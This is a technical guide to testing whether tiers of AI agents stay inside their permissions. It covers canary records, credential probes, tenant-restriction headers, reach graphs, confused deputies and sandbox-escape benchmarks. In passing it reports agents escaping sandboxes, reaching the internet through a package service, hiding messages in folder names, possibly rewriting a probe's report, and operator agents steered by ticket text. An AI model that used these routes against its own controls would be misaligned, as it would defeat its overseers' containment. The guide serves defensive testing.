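Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration in which an agent can read a protected document only if both the agent and its user have permission. A user named Bob has permission to read finance and admin documents, and an agent called summarizer-tech has permission to read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses summarizer-tech, the only protected documents it can read are the finance ones.

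In a system like this, a refusal tests the agent's own limit only if the user is allowed to read the document. If Bob asks summarizer-tech for a human-resources document, neither he nor the agent has access, so the tester can't tell from the refusal whether the agent's limit works. Carol may read human-resources documents, so a refusal when she asks tests the agent's limit. To test Bob's limit, the tester can have him ask through reviewer-general, an agent that may read everything. The tester should also send a request with no user attached, which Red Hat's policy is meant to deny.

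If the company's reader agents act for employees, the tester should probe production on behalf of an employee who is allowed to read it. Microsoft says teams often fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mix of both. The tester needs to know this before choosing which accounts to use.

### Reading and changing a canary record

The owner of the production workspace should create the canary, such as a repository with one file containing a random phrase. The repository shouldn't hold real code or start any automatic process, because a harmless edit could then trigger a deployment.

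The tester requests that exact file with each credential from the inventory. If the reply contains the phrase, the tier has read access. Requesting the file is better than listing everything in the workspace, which might expose the names of real projects. A list can also be misleading, because GitHub omits repositories the credential can't access without returning an error.

For the write, the tester tries to add a dated line to the file, then has an operator read it, because some services block a write without reporting an error. Supabase explains how that happens in Postgres, the database software it hosts. Postgres makes two kinds of check:

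| Reason for the refusal | What Postgres does |
|---|---|
| The caller has no permission for this operation on the table | Returns error 42501 |
| A policy forbids the new contents of the row | Returns error 42501 |
| A policy hides the existing row from the caller | Changes no rows and returns no error |

In the last case, a test that expects an error would report a failure even though the policy worked. Supabase's sample tests follow each blocked change with a read by the row's owner to confirm the row is intact. A permitted write that matches no rows doesn't produce an error either, so for the positive control, the tests require the database to return the new value.

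Supabase recommends separate policies for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows, so a blocked change doesn't show that the deletion policy works. The tester should also try any views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, because Postgres views bypass row policies by default and can return rows that the table would hide.

Finally, the tester looks for the attempts in the audit log. Microsoft recommends that logs of agents' actions include the agent's identity, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. The entry for the reader's probe should show the reader's credential, the canary and a denial. The log should also show the operator's successful read. If neither entry appears, the result is inconclusive.

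### Reading the replies

Since services use status codes differently, the table gives only a starting point.

| Reply | Usual meaning | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | The service didn't accept the credential | Try the same credential on a resource it may use |
| 403 | The service understood the request and refused it | Check the message and the log for the reason |
| 404 | The resource doesn't exist, or the service is hiding it | Have a permitted identity send the same request |
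| 200 with an empty list | Nothing matched, or a policy hid the results | Request the canary by name and repeat the positive control |
| 400 or 422 | The request was malformed | Correct the request |
| 429 | The caller sent too many requests | Wait, then repeat the probe |

The web standard RFC 9110, quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023), defines 401 as the reply to a request that lacks valid credentials "for the target resource". An expired token is a common cause, but if the same token can still be used to read a staging file, the 401 may be a real refusal. A 401 is also the right result when the tester is confirming that a token has been revoked.

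Signing in again makes no difference to a 403, according to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers. The error message may identify the cause. For example, GitHub's "Resource not accessible by personal access token" means that the token lacks a permission. A 403 with a header showing that no requests remain in the current period results from a rate limit.

Services other than GitHub may also return a 404 to hide a refusal, according to MDN. A mistake in the address, such as an unencoded slash, can also cause a 404. The positive control should therefore copy the address exactly from the probe, because retyping it could correct the mistake.

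An empty list is harder to interpret. Supabase's *Why is my select returning an empty data array* says the usual cause is a row policy, but a search that matches nothing gives the same result. The page suggests turning off the policies to see whether the rows appear. A tester should do that only in a test copy, because anyone with permission to use the table could then read all of it.

A 429 response means the tester has sent too many requests, so it doesn't show whether the agent has access. GitHub's response may specify how long to wait. If it doesn't, GitHub advises waiting at least a minute, and longer after each further failure. It warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while over the limit, which could also stop the company's real agents from working.

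### The reader tier and the production workspace

The access matrix allows readers to connect to production but not to read or write there. Suppose a tester searches a reader's sandbox and finds three credentials: the token the company issued to readers, a browser session signed in to the reader's account, and a build system's token in an old configuration file. The build token belongs to a separate account that can read every workspace.

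The tester tries each of the three credentials on a production canary. In these invented results, an operator can read and change the canary throughout, and every credential gives read access to a staging file.

| Credential | Read the canary | Change the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Issued token | 404, denial in log | 403, denial in log, file unchanged |
| Build token | The canary's phrase | 403, denial in log, file unchanged |
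| Browser session | Search returned an empty list | 429 |

Three of the six probes ended in a confirmed refusal. The build token's read succeeded, so A(reader, production, read) = deny is false, whatever the other credentials can do. The test of the write restriction is still inconclusive because of the 429 (rate-limit) response.

The tester then uses the browser session to request the canary by its exact address and gets a 404, and the log shows a denial. After a pause, the tester tries to write to the file from the same session and gets a 403. The log shows that denial too, and the file hasn't changed. The write restriction now passes for all three credentials, but the read restriction still fails.

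If the tester had used only the issued token, both restrictions would have passed. The company should revoke the token in the configuration file and give the build system a new one that works only where it needs to. Deleting the file from this sandbox wouldn't be enough, because other sandboxes made from the same image probably contain the same token.

### Accounts the organisation did not issue

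An agent might also get a credential from outside the company. A web page or document could contain one, or the agent could open a free account. If the cloud service's hostname is on the allowlist, the agent could then send company data to a workspace that the company doesn't control. Tightening permissions on the company's own accounts wouldn't prevent this, because the outside workspace has its own administrator.

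Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* explains that filtering by address can't separate personal accounts from company accounts, because both use the same addresses. Several providers instead let a company's proxy add a header listing the approved workspaces, and they refuse access to any others. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. Microsoft's table of these headers covers ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox.

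These headers divide accounts at different levels. ChatGPT's takes the ID of a workspace, and GitHub's takes the ID of an enterprise, which can contain many organisations. If staging and production belong to the same GitHub enterprise, the header will let readers reach both, so the company still needs the credential tests above.

Providers also check the headers at different points. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a check at login. Anthropic's header also covers API keys and OAuth tokens. A blocked request returns a 403 with the code "tenant_restriction_violation", so the tester can identify which control blocked it.

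Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, a guide for its government service, describes how to test the header without an outside account. The administrator temporarily sets the proxy's list to a workspace the company doesn't own, then tries the company's own account. The service should refuse the request, then accept it once the real workspace is back on the list. Testing on a copy of the proxy is safer, since the wrong list would lock everyone out.

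The guide includes another test for a mistake that normal use doesn't reveal. The proxy should replace any copy of the header that the agent sends, but some administrators configure it to add a second copy. To check, the tester leaves the unowned workspace on the proxy's list and sends a request with the company's real workspace in the header. A 403 means the proxy replaced the header, a 400 means both copies reached Anthropic, and a 200 means the agent's copy took effect. A request with no header isn't restricted, so the tester must also confirm that the sandbox can't bypass the proxy.

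#### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes a header that the proxy adds to requests for Microsoft's sign-in pages. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, then applies the company's policy on outside workspaces. When a company uses its own proxy for this, the restriction covers only signing in, so it doesn't stop an agent from using a token obtained elsewhere or opening an anonymous link to a shared file.

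Microsoft has a further protection in preview that also checks access to the resource. The version for managed Windows devices doesn't cover Chrome, Firefox or programs built on Microsoft's .NET framework, so it does little to restrict an agent in a Linux sandbox. Microsoft's network service, Global Secure Access, can apply the restriction on any platform. According to a newer edition of the guide for Microsoft's China cloud, after sign-in that service protects only Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft's cloud services.

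To test the header, a company can create a second Microsoft workspace and try to sign in to it from the sandbox with a service principal, an identity made for software. The policy should block the sign-in with error AADSTS5000211. The log entry appears only in the workspace that received the attempt, not in the one where the company set the policy, which is another reason to own both.

Google's header lists the domains whose accounts may sign in. It doesn't necessarily block anonymous access, and services that need no sign-in, such as Google Search and YouTube, stay available. Google's instructions apply to traffic for google.com, but many Google APIs use googleapis.com, so a tester should check those separately.

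Agents often use service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. The administrator permits them by adding a general value, gserviceaccounts.com, to the list. Google's guide doesn't say whether this value admits only the company's own service accounts. A tester can find out by creating a service account in a separate Google organisation that the company owns and trying to use it from the sandbox.

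#### AWS data perimeters

AWS uses policies instead of a header. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes controls that let only trusted identities use trusted resources from expected networks. The important policy for a company worried about outside credentials is on its VPC endpoint, a private connection between the company's network and an AWS service. According to AWS, this policy can check that a resource belongs to the company's organisation. *Perimeter implementation* says the aim is to let the company's networks reach only its own resources, "regardless of the principal involved".

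AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* gives a short example for Amazon's S3 storage. It allows a request only if the identity and the resource both belong to one named organisation. Four probes cover the combinations:

| Identity | Resource | Expected result | Policies that can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Company's | Allowed | None of the perimeter policies |
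| Company's | Outside | Refused | Policy on the company's identities, or on the endpoint |
| Outside | Company's | Refused | Policy on the company's resources, or on the endpoint |
| Outside | Outside | Refused | Policy on the endpoint |

A company is most likely to forget the last combination, since it owns neither the identity nor the resource. Only the endpoint's policy can stop the request, and only if the request goes through the endpoint. The tester should therefore also try the service's ordinary public address from the sandbox. If the company restricts its identities to expected networks, the tester can also make a request with a tier's valid credential from a machine outside those networks, which AWS should refuse.

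AWS calls these controls coarse-grained and says they don't replace detailed permissions. The example policy treats everything in the organisation as trusted. If the customer-records account belongs to the same organisation as the sandboxes, a reader's request would satisfy the policy, and only the reader's permissions and the account's would stop it. A company can narrow the conditions to a particular account or part of the organisation.

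### Staying within the provider's terms

The company should create and own a separate workspace for every outside account in these tests. Trying to open another customer's workspace would be an attack, even if the tester expected a refusal. Providers have different rules about security testing and extra accounts, so the tester should read the rules first and ask the provider in writing about anything unclear. A few ordinary requests to the company's own workspaces are much less likely to cause trouble than an automated scan.

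Once a probe has returned the canary's phrase, the tester should stop using that credential to look around. Tests of riskier operations, such as deleting a repository or inviting a member, need a disposable repository and a company-owned account to invite. Database tests are easier to clean up. Supabase's sample tests run inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can undo together. They create their own records and cancel the transaction at the end.

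The tester should decode tokens on a company machine, not on a public website, because an unexpired token works for anyone who copies it. Okta removed the real hostnames and email addresses before publishing its decoded tokens. The tester should take the same care with test reports, particularly if the company stores them in a workspace its agents can read.

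## Indirect routes through shared services, tools and other agents

An indirect route is a path to a restricted resource through something the tier is allowed to use. Suppose a company's reader tier passes every direct test: its sandbox can't connect to the customer-records account, none of its credentials work there, and the logs show each refusal. A reader agent may still be able to file a ticket asking for a customer's details. If an operator agent handles the ticket, it might look up the record and paste it into the reply. The reader would then have the record without breaking any access rule.

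### Reach as a path in a graph

To look for indirect routes, a tester can draw a graph whose nodes are identities, services and stores of data. An edge from one node to another means one of two things:

- **Can use:** the first node can send requests that the second carries out.
- **Can write where the other reads:** the first node can put data in a place where the second will read it.

A tier's reach is every node that a path from the tier leads to. To find it, the tester starts with the tier and repeatedly adds every node one edge away from those already included, until there are no new nodes to add.

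The ticket example needs only three edges.

| Edge | Type | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to operator | Can write where the other reads | Operators read the tickets that readers file |
| Operator to customer records | Can use | Operators may read and change the records |
| Operator to reader | Can write where the other reads | Readers see the replies to their tickets |

Because a path runs from reader to operator to customer records, a reader might be able to get a record changed. To learn what a record contains, the reader also needs a way to receive the answer, which the operator's reply provides. Even if the company stopped operators from replying, a ticket could still lead an operator to delete a record.

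Ten of the 45 cells in the matrix are actions denied to readers. Operators are allowed six of those actions: write to staging, read and write production, and connect to, read and write the customer records. Readers might therefore get around six of their ten restrictions through the ticket queue, even if all ten direct tests pass. The firewall hole that let operators load the finance login page would add a seventh.

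A path shows only that a transfer is possible. The operator might refuse, or the company might want operators to answer some requests, such as a question about when a customer's delivery is due. One objection to the method is that agents in most companies share a ticket queue or a chat channel, so a graph would connect nearly everything. The tester can make the graph more useful by recording what each edge can carry. An agent can ask for anything in a free-text ticket, but if it has to use a form with three fixed requests, the tester can try them all.

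Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, illustrate the difference between having permission to read a file and getting its contents. In their example, two users share a mailbox file. Charlie copies his private file into the mailbox, and Baker reads it there. Baker now has the contents, although he never gets permission to read the original and won't see later changes to it.

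Bishop and Snyder describe four basic ways for information to travel:

- The source writes to a store that the recipient reads, as in the mailbox example.
- A go-between reads the source and writes to a place that belongs to the recipient.
- The recipient reads from a go-between that can read the source.
- The source writes to a go-between, which then writes to the recipient.

These steps can combine into long paths, but a computer can check for a path between two nodes in time proportional to the size of the graph. A path cannot go directly from one passive store to another, because neither can copy data to the other. If readers write to one storage area and operators read from another, there is no route from the readers to the operators unless some program copies files between the two areas. Backup jobs, synchronisation scripts and build systems therefore need their own nodes, even if nobody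 thinks of them as users.

### The confused deputy

An operator that looks up a record for a reader is a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user named that file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

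A direct test would have missed this, because the system would have stopped the user from writing to the billing file directly. Hardy rejects several obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to any file in the directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could have checked for the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to add each new one to a list of blocked names.

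The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Similarly, if an administrator gives operator agents access to a new database, reader agents may gain an indirect route to it even though nobody changed the reader tier's permissions. A change to a higher tier's permissions is therefore a reason to repeat the indirect tests for the tiers below it.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy recommends capabilities instead. A capability is a token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one.

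For agents, the nearest equivalent is to have the operator handle each ticket with a credential limited to what the ticket's author may do. Red Hat's demonstration similarly requires both the agent and its user to have permission. The drawback is that operators can no longer do anything for readers that readers couldn't do themselves. If the company wants operators to restart a test server when a reader asks, it needs a separate credential for that task.

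An AI deputy may be easier to confuse than the compiler, which kept the file name separate from its own instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four general-purpose assistants, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, the text that the model works from. In an operator built this way, a ticket's text sits next to the company's instructions, and the model has to determine which to follow.

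Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, so a company's own operators may do better. A tester can check by identifying which component would block the request if the model followed a bad ticket. If the only safeguard is the operator's prompt, no access control protects the customer records from that ticket.

### Whether a right can ever leak

The graph describes the system at one moment, but agents can change it during a run by inviting a member, issuing a token or creating a repository. A tester wants to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could give readers access to customer records. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) call this the safety question and prove that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

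Their model starts with an access matrix and adds commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, makes changes such as adding a right or creating a file. For example, one command lets a file's owner give anyone permission to read it. The starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would put that right in a cell that didn't have it.

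The proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Entries in the matrix represent the machine's memory, and commands carry out its steps. The right being tested leaks only if the program reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it will reach that state, so none can answer the safety question for every possible system. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors elsewhere in the paper, but this result stands.

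The question is decidable for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm exists if each command makes only one change, although such a system couldn't create a file and record its owner in one command. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* says that in systems that never delete anything, the question is decidable if each command checks for a single right, but becomes undecidable if commands may check for two.

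The take-grant model is more useful because it allows people to share rights and create new objects, yet still has a fast algorithm. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, introduced that algorithm. The model represents the system as a graph that users can change in four ways:

| Rule | What a user can do | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Take | Copy rights from a node it has "take" power over | A reader finds an operator's token in a file |
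| Grant | Give its own rights to a node it has "grant" power over | An operator invites a reader to a workspace |
| Create | Make a new node and get rights over it | A builder creates a repository |
| Remove | Give up some of its own rights | An operator gives up access to production |

The time needed to answer the safety question grows linearly with the size of the graph, even though users can create any number of new nodes. The examples with agents are loose comparisons, because a real cloud service has many rules that the take-grant model leaves out.

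The undecidability result means that no tool can certify every conceivable permission system, but as Harrison and colleagues point out, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. A company can make its own system easier to analyse by limiting how permissions change. If no tier may issue credentials, create identities or invite members during a run, the permissions stay fixed and the tester only needs to search for paths. If operators may invite readers only to staging, the tester can add the access those invitations would give and search again.

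Limiting the number of users and files makes the question decidable, but Harrison and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete even when no command can create users or files, so the worst cases probably take exponential time.

Any such analysis also depends on whom the company trusts. An owner can always give away access, so including the owner would make every system look unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" users from the matrix before asking the question. If the company removed its operator agents because it trusts them, the analysis would miss the ticket route, so the company should keep any agent that acts on text from a lower tier.

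### Common edges

Five kinds of shared component deserve a place in almost any reach graph.

| Component | Possible indirect route | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | One tier's files reach another tier, or the mirror connects to places the tier can't | Try to store a marked file, then look for it from another tier |
| Shared storage | One tier leaves data that another reads | Put markers in file contents and names, then search from the other tier |
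| Tool server | The server uses its own credential for every caller | Ask the tool for a canary record |
| Higher-tier agent | The agent acts on a ticket, comment or document | Put a marker in the text, then look for it in the agent's input |
| Provider-run tool | The provider's machine contacts the internet | Ask the tool to fetch a marked address, then check that server's log |

A package mirror can be part of a longer path. Suppose a build job builds internal packages from code in the staging workspace and publishes them on the mirror, where operators install them. Builders can't write to the mirror, so a test of their direct access passes. But they can write to staging, so their code can reach an operator's sandbox through the build job and the mirror. Each step is an ordinary part of software development. The graph should also include the mirror's own connections, since OpenAI's agents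 reached the internet through a package service after direct connections had failed.

Agents with shared storage can pass data through file names, folder names, comments and labels as well as file contents. OpenAI's agents at one point exchanged messages in folder names. A test that searches only inside files would miss such messages. Caches and logs also count as shared storage if one tier can influence what goes into them and another can read them.

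A tool server is a program that performs actions such as database searches for agents. If it logs in to the database with one powerful account, every request reaches the database under the same identity, whether it came from a reader or an operator. The server then has the same problem as Tymshare's compiler. Testing the reader's own token against the database won't reveal this problem, so the tester has to call the tool as a reader and request the canary.

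It helps to test whether a higher-tier agent reads the lower tier's text separately from whether a control would stop it from acting on that text. A marker in the text can show whether the agent reads it. To test the control, a script can send the forbidden request in a test copy of the system, using the operator's credential and the reader's ticket number. If the company has a gateway that limits what operators may do for readers, the gateway should refuse the request.

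#### Tools that run at the model provider

METR notes that a sandbox's network rules don't govern web search and other tools that run on the model provider's machines. An agent calls these tools through an ordinary request to the model, so the connection to the outside site doesn't start in the sandbox.

Disabling web search may leave other routes open. A request can include the address of an image or document for the provider to download. Hawk's optional block on web search also covers such addresses, references to files by ID and code execution with network access. Blocking file IDs could also help keep agents separate, since two agents that share a provider account might be able to use the same stored file.

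The block applies only if the platform's operator has turned it on, the whole evaluation set runs at the strict level, and the set uses restricted credentials. Marking one task as strict in a standard set isn't enough, because all the tasks share one token for calling the model. METR has Hawk warn about this at launch. A pass in a fully strict set doesn't show that the block applies to the same task in a mixed set.

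To test the route, the company can create a page with a random URL on its own public server and ask the provider's tool to fetch it, using the tier's usual model credential. If the server's log shows a visit to the page, the route is open. The visit will come from the provider's network, so the tester should search the log for the random URL instead of the sandbox's IP address. As a positive control, the tester can send the same request from a tier that is allowed to use the tool. A search tool needs a different test, because it may return results from an existing index without visiting any page.

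### Testing an edge with a marker

A marker is a random string that the tester sends from one side of an edge and looks for on the other. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a different marker for each edge.
2. Send it from the first node, using that node's own identity.
3. Wait until any jobs that might copy it have run.
4. Search everything the second node can read, using the second node's identity.
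5. Repeat with another marker in a place the second node is known to read, as a positive control.

If the tester finds the marker, the edge exists. If the tester finds only the control, that is evidence against that route during the test period. A ten-minute test could still miss a nightly build job that carries the marker across later.

Using a separate marker for each tier and service lets the tester check many routes at once. With three tiers and five shared services, the tester tries to plant 15 markers, one from each tier in each service. Each tier then searches for the ten markers that the other two tiers tried to plant. The results also include longer routes, if the jobs along them have had time to run. If the marker that a reader planted in the mirror appears in an operator's log, the tester knows where it started but may need more markers to identify which components carried it.

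Markers can go missing even when information gets through. An agent summarising a ticket may drop the marker because it is a meaningless string, so the tester should search the agent's input as well as its output. The tester also needs to unpack compressed files before searching them. Some systems shorten long names or remove punctuation, so a fairly short marker of letters and numbers is safest.

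The test can also cause a false alarm. If the script prints its markers to a log that operators read, the tester will find them there even if readers have no route to operators. The list of markers should stay outside every system under test.

A marker should contain no instructions. Asking a live operator to delete something would test the route, but could cause a real deletion. The tester can first use a harmless marker to confirm that the operator reads tickets from readers, then use a disposable copy and a canary record to test what the operator can do in response.

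### Finding paths from the configuration

Probes and markers test one case at a time, so they can miss access that exists only under certain conditions. Automated analysis of the configuration can cover every case the rules allow. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer does this for access policies, which are sets of statements that allow or forbid requests.

Its original engine uses a program called Zelkova, described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018). Zelkova translates a policy into logical formulas and uses a solver to determine whether any request could satisfy them. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) builds on Zelkova to determine who has access.

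They give an example with three statements. One allows requests from network A or B. Another allows requests from organisation 2. The last forbids requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Together, the statements have these effects:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
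| Any other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

A tester from organisation 2 working on network B would be refused access, and the log would contain an entry for the refusal. The same identity would get in from any other network, so a tester who ran only one probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the identity was blocked everywhere.

There are 10<sup>12</sup> possible AWS account numbers and 2<sup>128</sup> possible IPv6 addresses, too many to try every request, so the engine groups requests by the values that appear in the policy. The table shows the nine resulting groups. The engine starts with the broadest description and splits it only where necessary, so it needs six Zelkova queries instead of nine. It produces three findings: anyone on network A has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network B.

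Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one finding, but a finding can also cover requests that the policy refuses. For example, the finding for organisation 2 includes its refused requests from network B. A tester should therefore confirm each finding with a probe from the right place. In tests on 165 of the more complex policies that customers were using, the engine took less than 430 milliseconds per finding for all but one.

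#### Combining several policies

One request may depend on several policies, and checking them separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request by a role called Ace in account 111 to read a file in account 222.

| Policy on the storage area | Policy on Ace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allows account 111 | None | Refused |
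| None | Allows the read | Refused |
| Allows account 111 | Allows the read | Allowed |

The storage policy never names Ace, so someone who analyzed only that policy would conclude that Ace has no access, even in the last case. They would miss the delegation, in which the storage owner trusts account 111 and that account passes the permission on to Ace.

Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows these delegations. They compared it with AWS's real authorisation engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. The same tests exposed two cases that AWS's documentation didn't describe correctly, which AWS then fixed. A company that based its expected test results on the documentation could have made the same mistakes.

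A problem can be very hard in the worst case but still manageable for the policies people actually write. Zelkova's problem is PSPACE-complete, like the safety question without creation commands, but Barnett and colleagues' tool, which uses Zelkova, answered 99% of a million real requests within 349 milliseconds.

In June 2025, AWS extended Access Analyzer to cover access from within a customer's own organisation (AWS, 2025). The customer selects important resources in S3 or two of AWS's database services, and the analyser checks daily which users and roles can reach them. If the company in the worked example kept its customer records in one of these services, the results might include an old build role that nobody had thought to test.

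#### Finding network paths

AWS's Reachability Analyzer searches for network routes in a similar way. According to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, it uses a formal model of AWS networks called Tiros. The model combines the settings of the customer's network with rules for how components such as firewalls and route tables behave. The analyzer can then determine whether traffic could get from a chosen source to a chosen destination.

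AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* guide explains that the tool sends no traffic. If it finds a route, it lists every step along the shortest one. If it finds none, it identifies one component that blocks the route, though there may be others. Closing only the shortest route would leave any longer ones open. To look for them, the tester can exclude a component of the first route and run the analysis again.

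### What the analysis misses

Each tool covers only what its model includes. Reachability Analyzer analyzes only IPv4 addresses, so it would check just one of the customer-records database's two addresses in the worked example. It also can't interpret firewall rules based on domain names, which many sandbox allowlists use. The network probes are still necessary in these cases.

IAM Access Analyzer doesn't report access by AWS's own services acting under their service identities, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. If a reader can get one of those services to fetch a file, the service is a deputy that won't appear in the findings, so the tester has to add it to the reach graph by hand.

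Access Analyzer won't show the ticket route either, because no AWS policy mentions the ticket queue. It would correctly report that operators can read the customer records and readers can't. The tester can still use its findings as edges in a larger graph. Once the tester adds the ticket queue as an edge from readers to operators, a simple search will find the full path.

Software flaws are harder to include in a model. A model might specify that a package mirror only downloads packages. Any proof based on that model then assumes that the mirror's code is correct. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the forbidden transfer can't happen in it, and calls a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model.

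The same limitation applies to newer methods for agents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must supply a machine-checked proof that each action stays within agreed limits. The proof protects against a malicious agent, but the limits hold in the real world only if the tool descriptions are accurate.

Comparing the analysis with the probes can reveal some of these errors. If the analysis finds no route but a marker gets through, the model is missing a component or the software doesn't behave as described. If the analysis finds a route but the probe fails, the tester should check the conditions in the finding before dismissing it, because the probe may have come from the wrong network. If neither finds a route, the company has better evidence than either could provide alone, but both could still have missed an unknown flaw in a shared service.

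## Using an AI agent as the tester, and how much a pass proves

The access matrix, the network suite and the reach graph all depend on somebody listing what to test, and nobody can list a flaw they don't know about. An organisation can also put an AI agent in the low tier, ask it to reach a restricted resource, and watch what it tries. The agent may find a route that nobody thought of. If it finds none, the boundary may be sound, or the agent may have missed a way through.

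### What an agent adds to a script

A scripted probe makes the same attempt every time, so if it is blocked on Monday and gets in on Tuesday, something in the system has probably changed. With an agent, the same change in results may only mean that it tried something different.

A script tries only what its writers thought to list. A suite that tried only the reader's issued token would have missed the build token in the old configuration file, but an agent looking through the files might well have tried it without being told to. AISI saw something similar while building SandboxEscapeBench, a set of exercises in which models try to break out of a container. Its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) reports that one model got out by a route the designers hadn't intended. A script by the same designers would presumably have left that route out.

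The two methods work well together, because the tester can add whatever the agent finds to the script. Once an agent has found the build token, a probe can check every new sandbox for it with almost no effort.

### Fixed checks in sandbox-probe and claude-sandbox

*sandbox-probe*, a program from the security company ControlPlane, runs a fixed series of tasks inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it could reach. A tester can start it by hand in a container, or, in a coding tool with its own sandbox, ask the agent to run it. The program prints its report as well as trying to save it, so the tester still gets the result if the sandbox blocks saving.

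According to ControlPlane, the program has no defence against an agent that intercepts its report and rewrites it. A tester can avoid this by having the harness start the program without involving the model. ControlPlane also says that the program's fast mode can miss sockets, the connection points that programs on one machine use to talk to each other, because it skips folders unlikely to hold anything interesting. A tester can use the slower mode for any result that matters. Somebody still has to compare the report with the access matrix, because a list of reachable resources doesn't show which ones the tier is supposed to reach.

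claude-sandbox's *Verification checks* describes a test that uses both a script and an agent. The project provides a sandbox for running Anthropic's Claude, and its test starts with 18 fixed checks on the live Claude process. They confirm, for example, that the process has no special privileges, that its environment doesn't contain the host machine's GitHub token, and that the folder for shared secrets is empty. If any check fails, the command names the broken defence and stops. If all 18 pass, a language model devises ten attempts to break out, each different from the others and from the fixed checks.

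That order saves effort because an agent isn't needed to find holes that a script can find in seconds. However, most of the 18 checks read the sandbox's settings and contents from inside and don't attempt forbidden access, so they are closer to a configuration review than to negative access tests.

The model labels each of its ten attempts as blocked, escaped or inconclusive. One escape fails the whole test, but inconclusive attempts don't, so a pipeline that checks only the command's exit code would record a pass even if all ten were inconclusive. A tester who reuses this design should count inconclusive attempts separately. The blocked attempts need positive controls, because "blocked" includes "not found" errors for files that the sandbox should hide.

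### What SandboxBench measures

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has 15 challenges for agents, built on AISI's Inspect framework. The agent tries to break out of a container in eight of them, send data past network controls in three, and find planted credentials in four. An organisation can also run the challenges against a copy of its own sandbox.

To get credit for a breakout, the agent must write a marker to a file on the host machine. A separate container checks for that file and its exact text, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of what happened. Each challenge has its own marker, so one success can't count towards another challenge. But a sandbox that let the agent read the host's files without writing to them would still be labelled "contained". A tier that must not read customer records needs a stricter test.

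In the data challenges, the scorer checks the agent's output for a planted secret, which should appear there after an outside server echoes it back. As described, that check might also pass an agent that printed the secret inside its sandbox and never sent it out. The outside server's log would be better evidence that the secret left the sandbox.

Inspect Evals published these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

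| Category | Challenges | Successes | Reasons for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking out | 8 | 5 | One sandbox had no planted hole, one lacked software the attempt needed, and one attempt was too complex |
| Sending data out | 3 | 3 | None |
| Finding credentials | 4 | 3 | The test environment lacked a mock service that should have held the credentials |

The total is 11 out of 15, or 73%. Only one of the four failures clearly reflects the agent's lack of skill. Another was the right result, since that sandbox had no deliberate hole, and the other two came from missing parts in the test environment. A tester who saw only four "contained" results couldn't have told these cases apart.

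The model also had a lot of help, including hints about techniques, administrator rights inside the container and preinstalled tools. Inspect Evals hasn't published scores without the hints. With the hints, the small model GPT-4o-mini broke out of the same five sandboxes as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exercises barely distinguish between models. All three models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

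### Anthropic's procedure for evaluation partners

On 31 August Anthropic published a procedure for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before an evaluation starts, the model under evaluation also tests the sandbox. It first reviews the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally everything runs inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs.

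Using the same model gives the tester roughly the same skills as the agent the sandbox has to contain. It also means the tester might escape the sandbox, which is why the other precautions matter.

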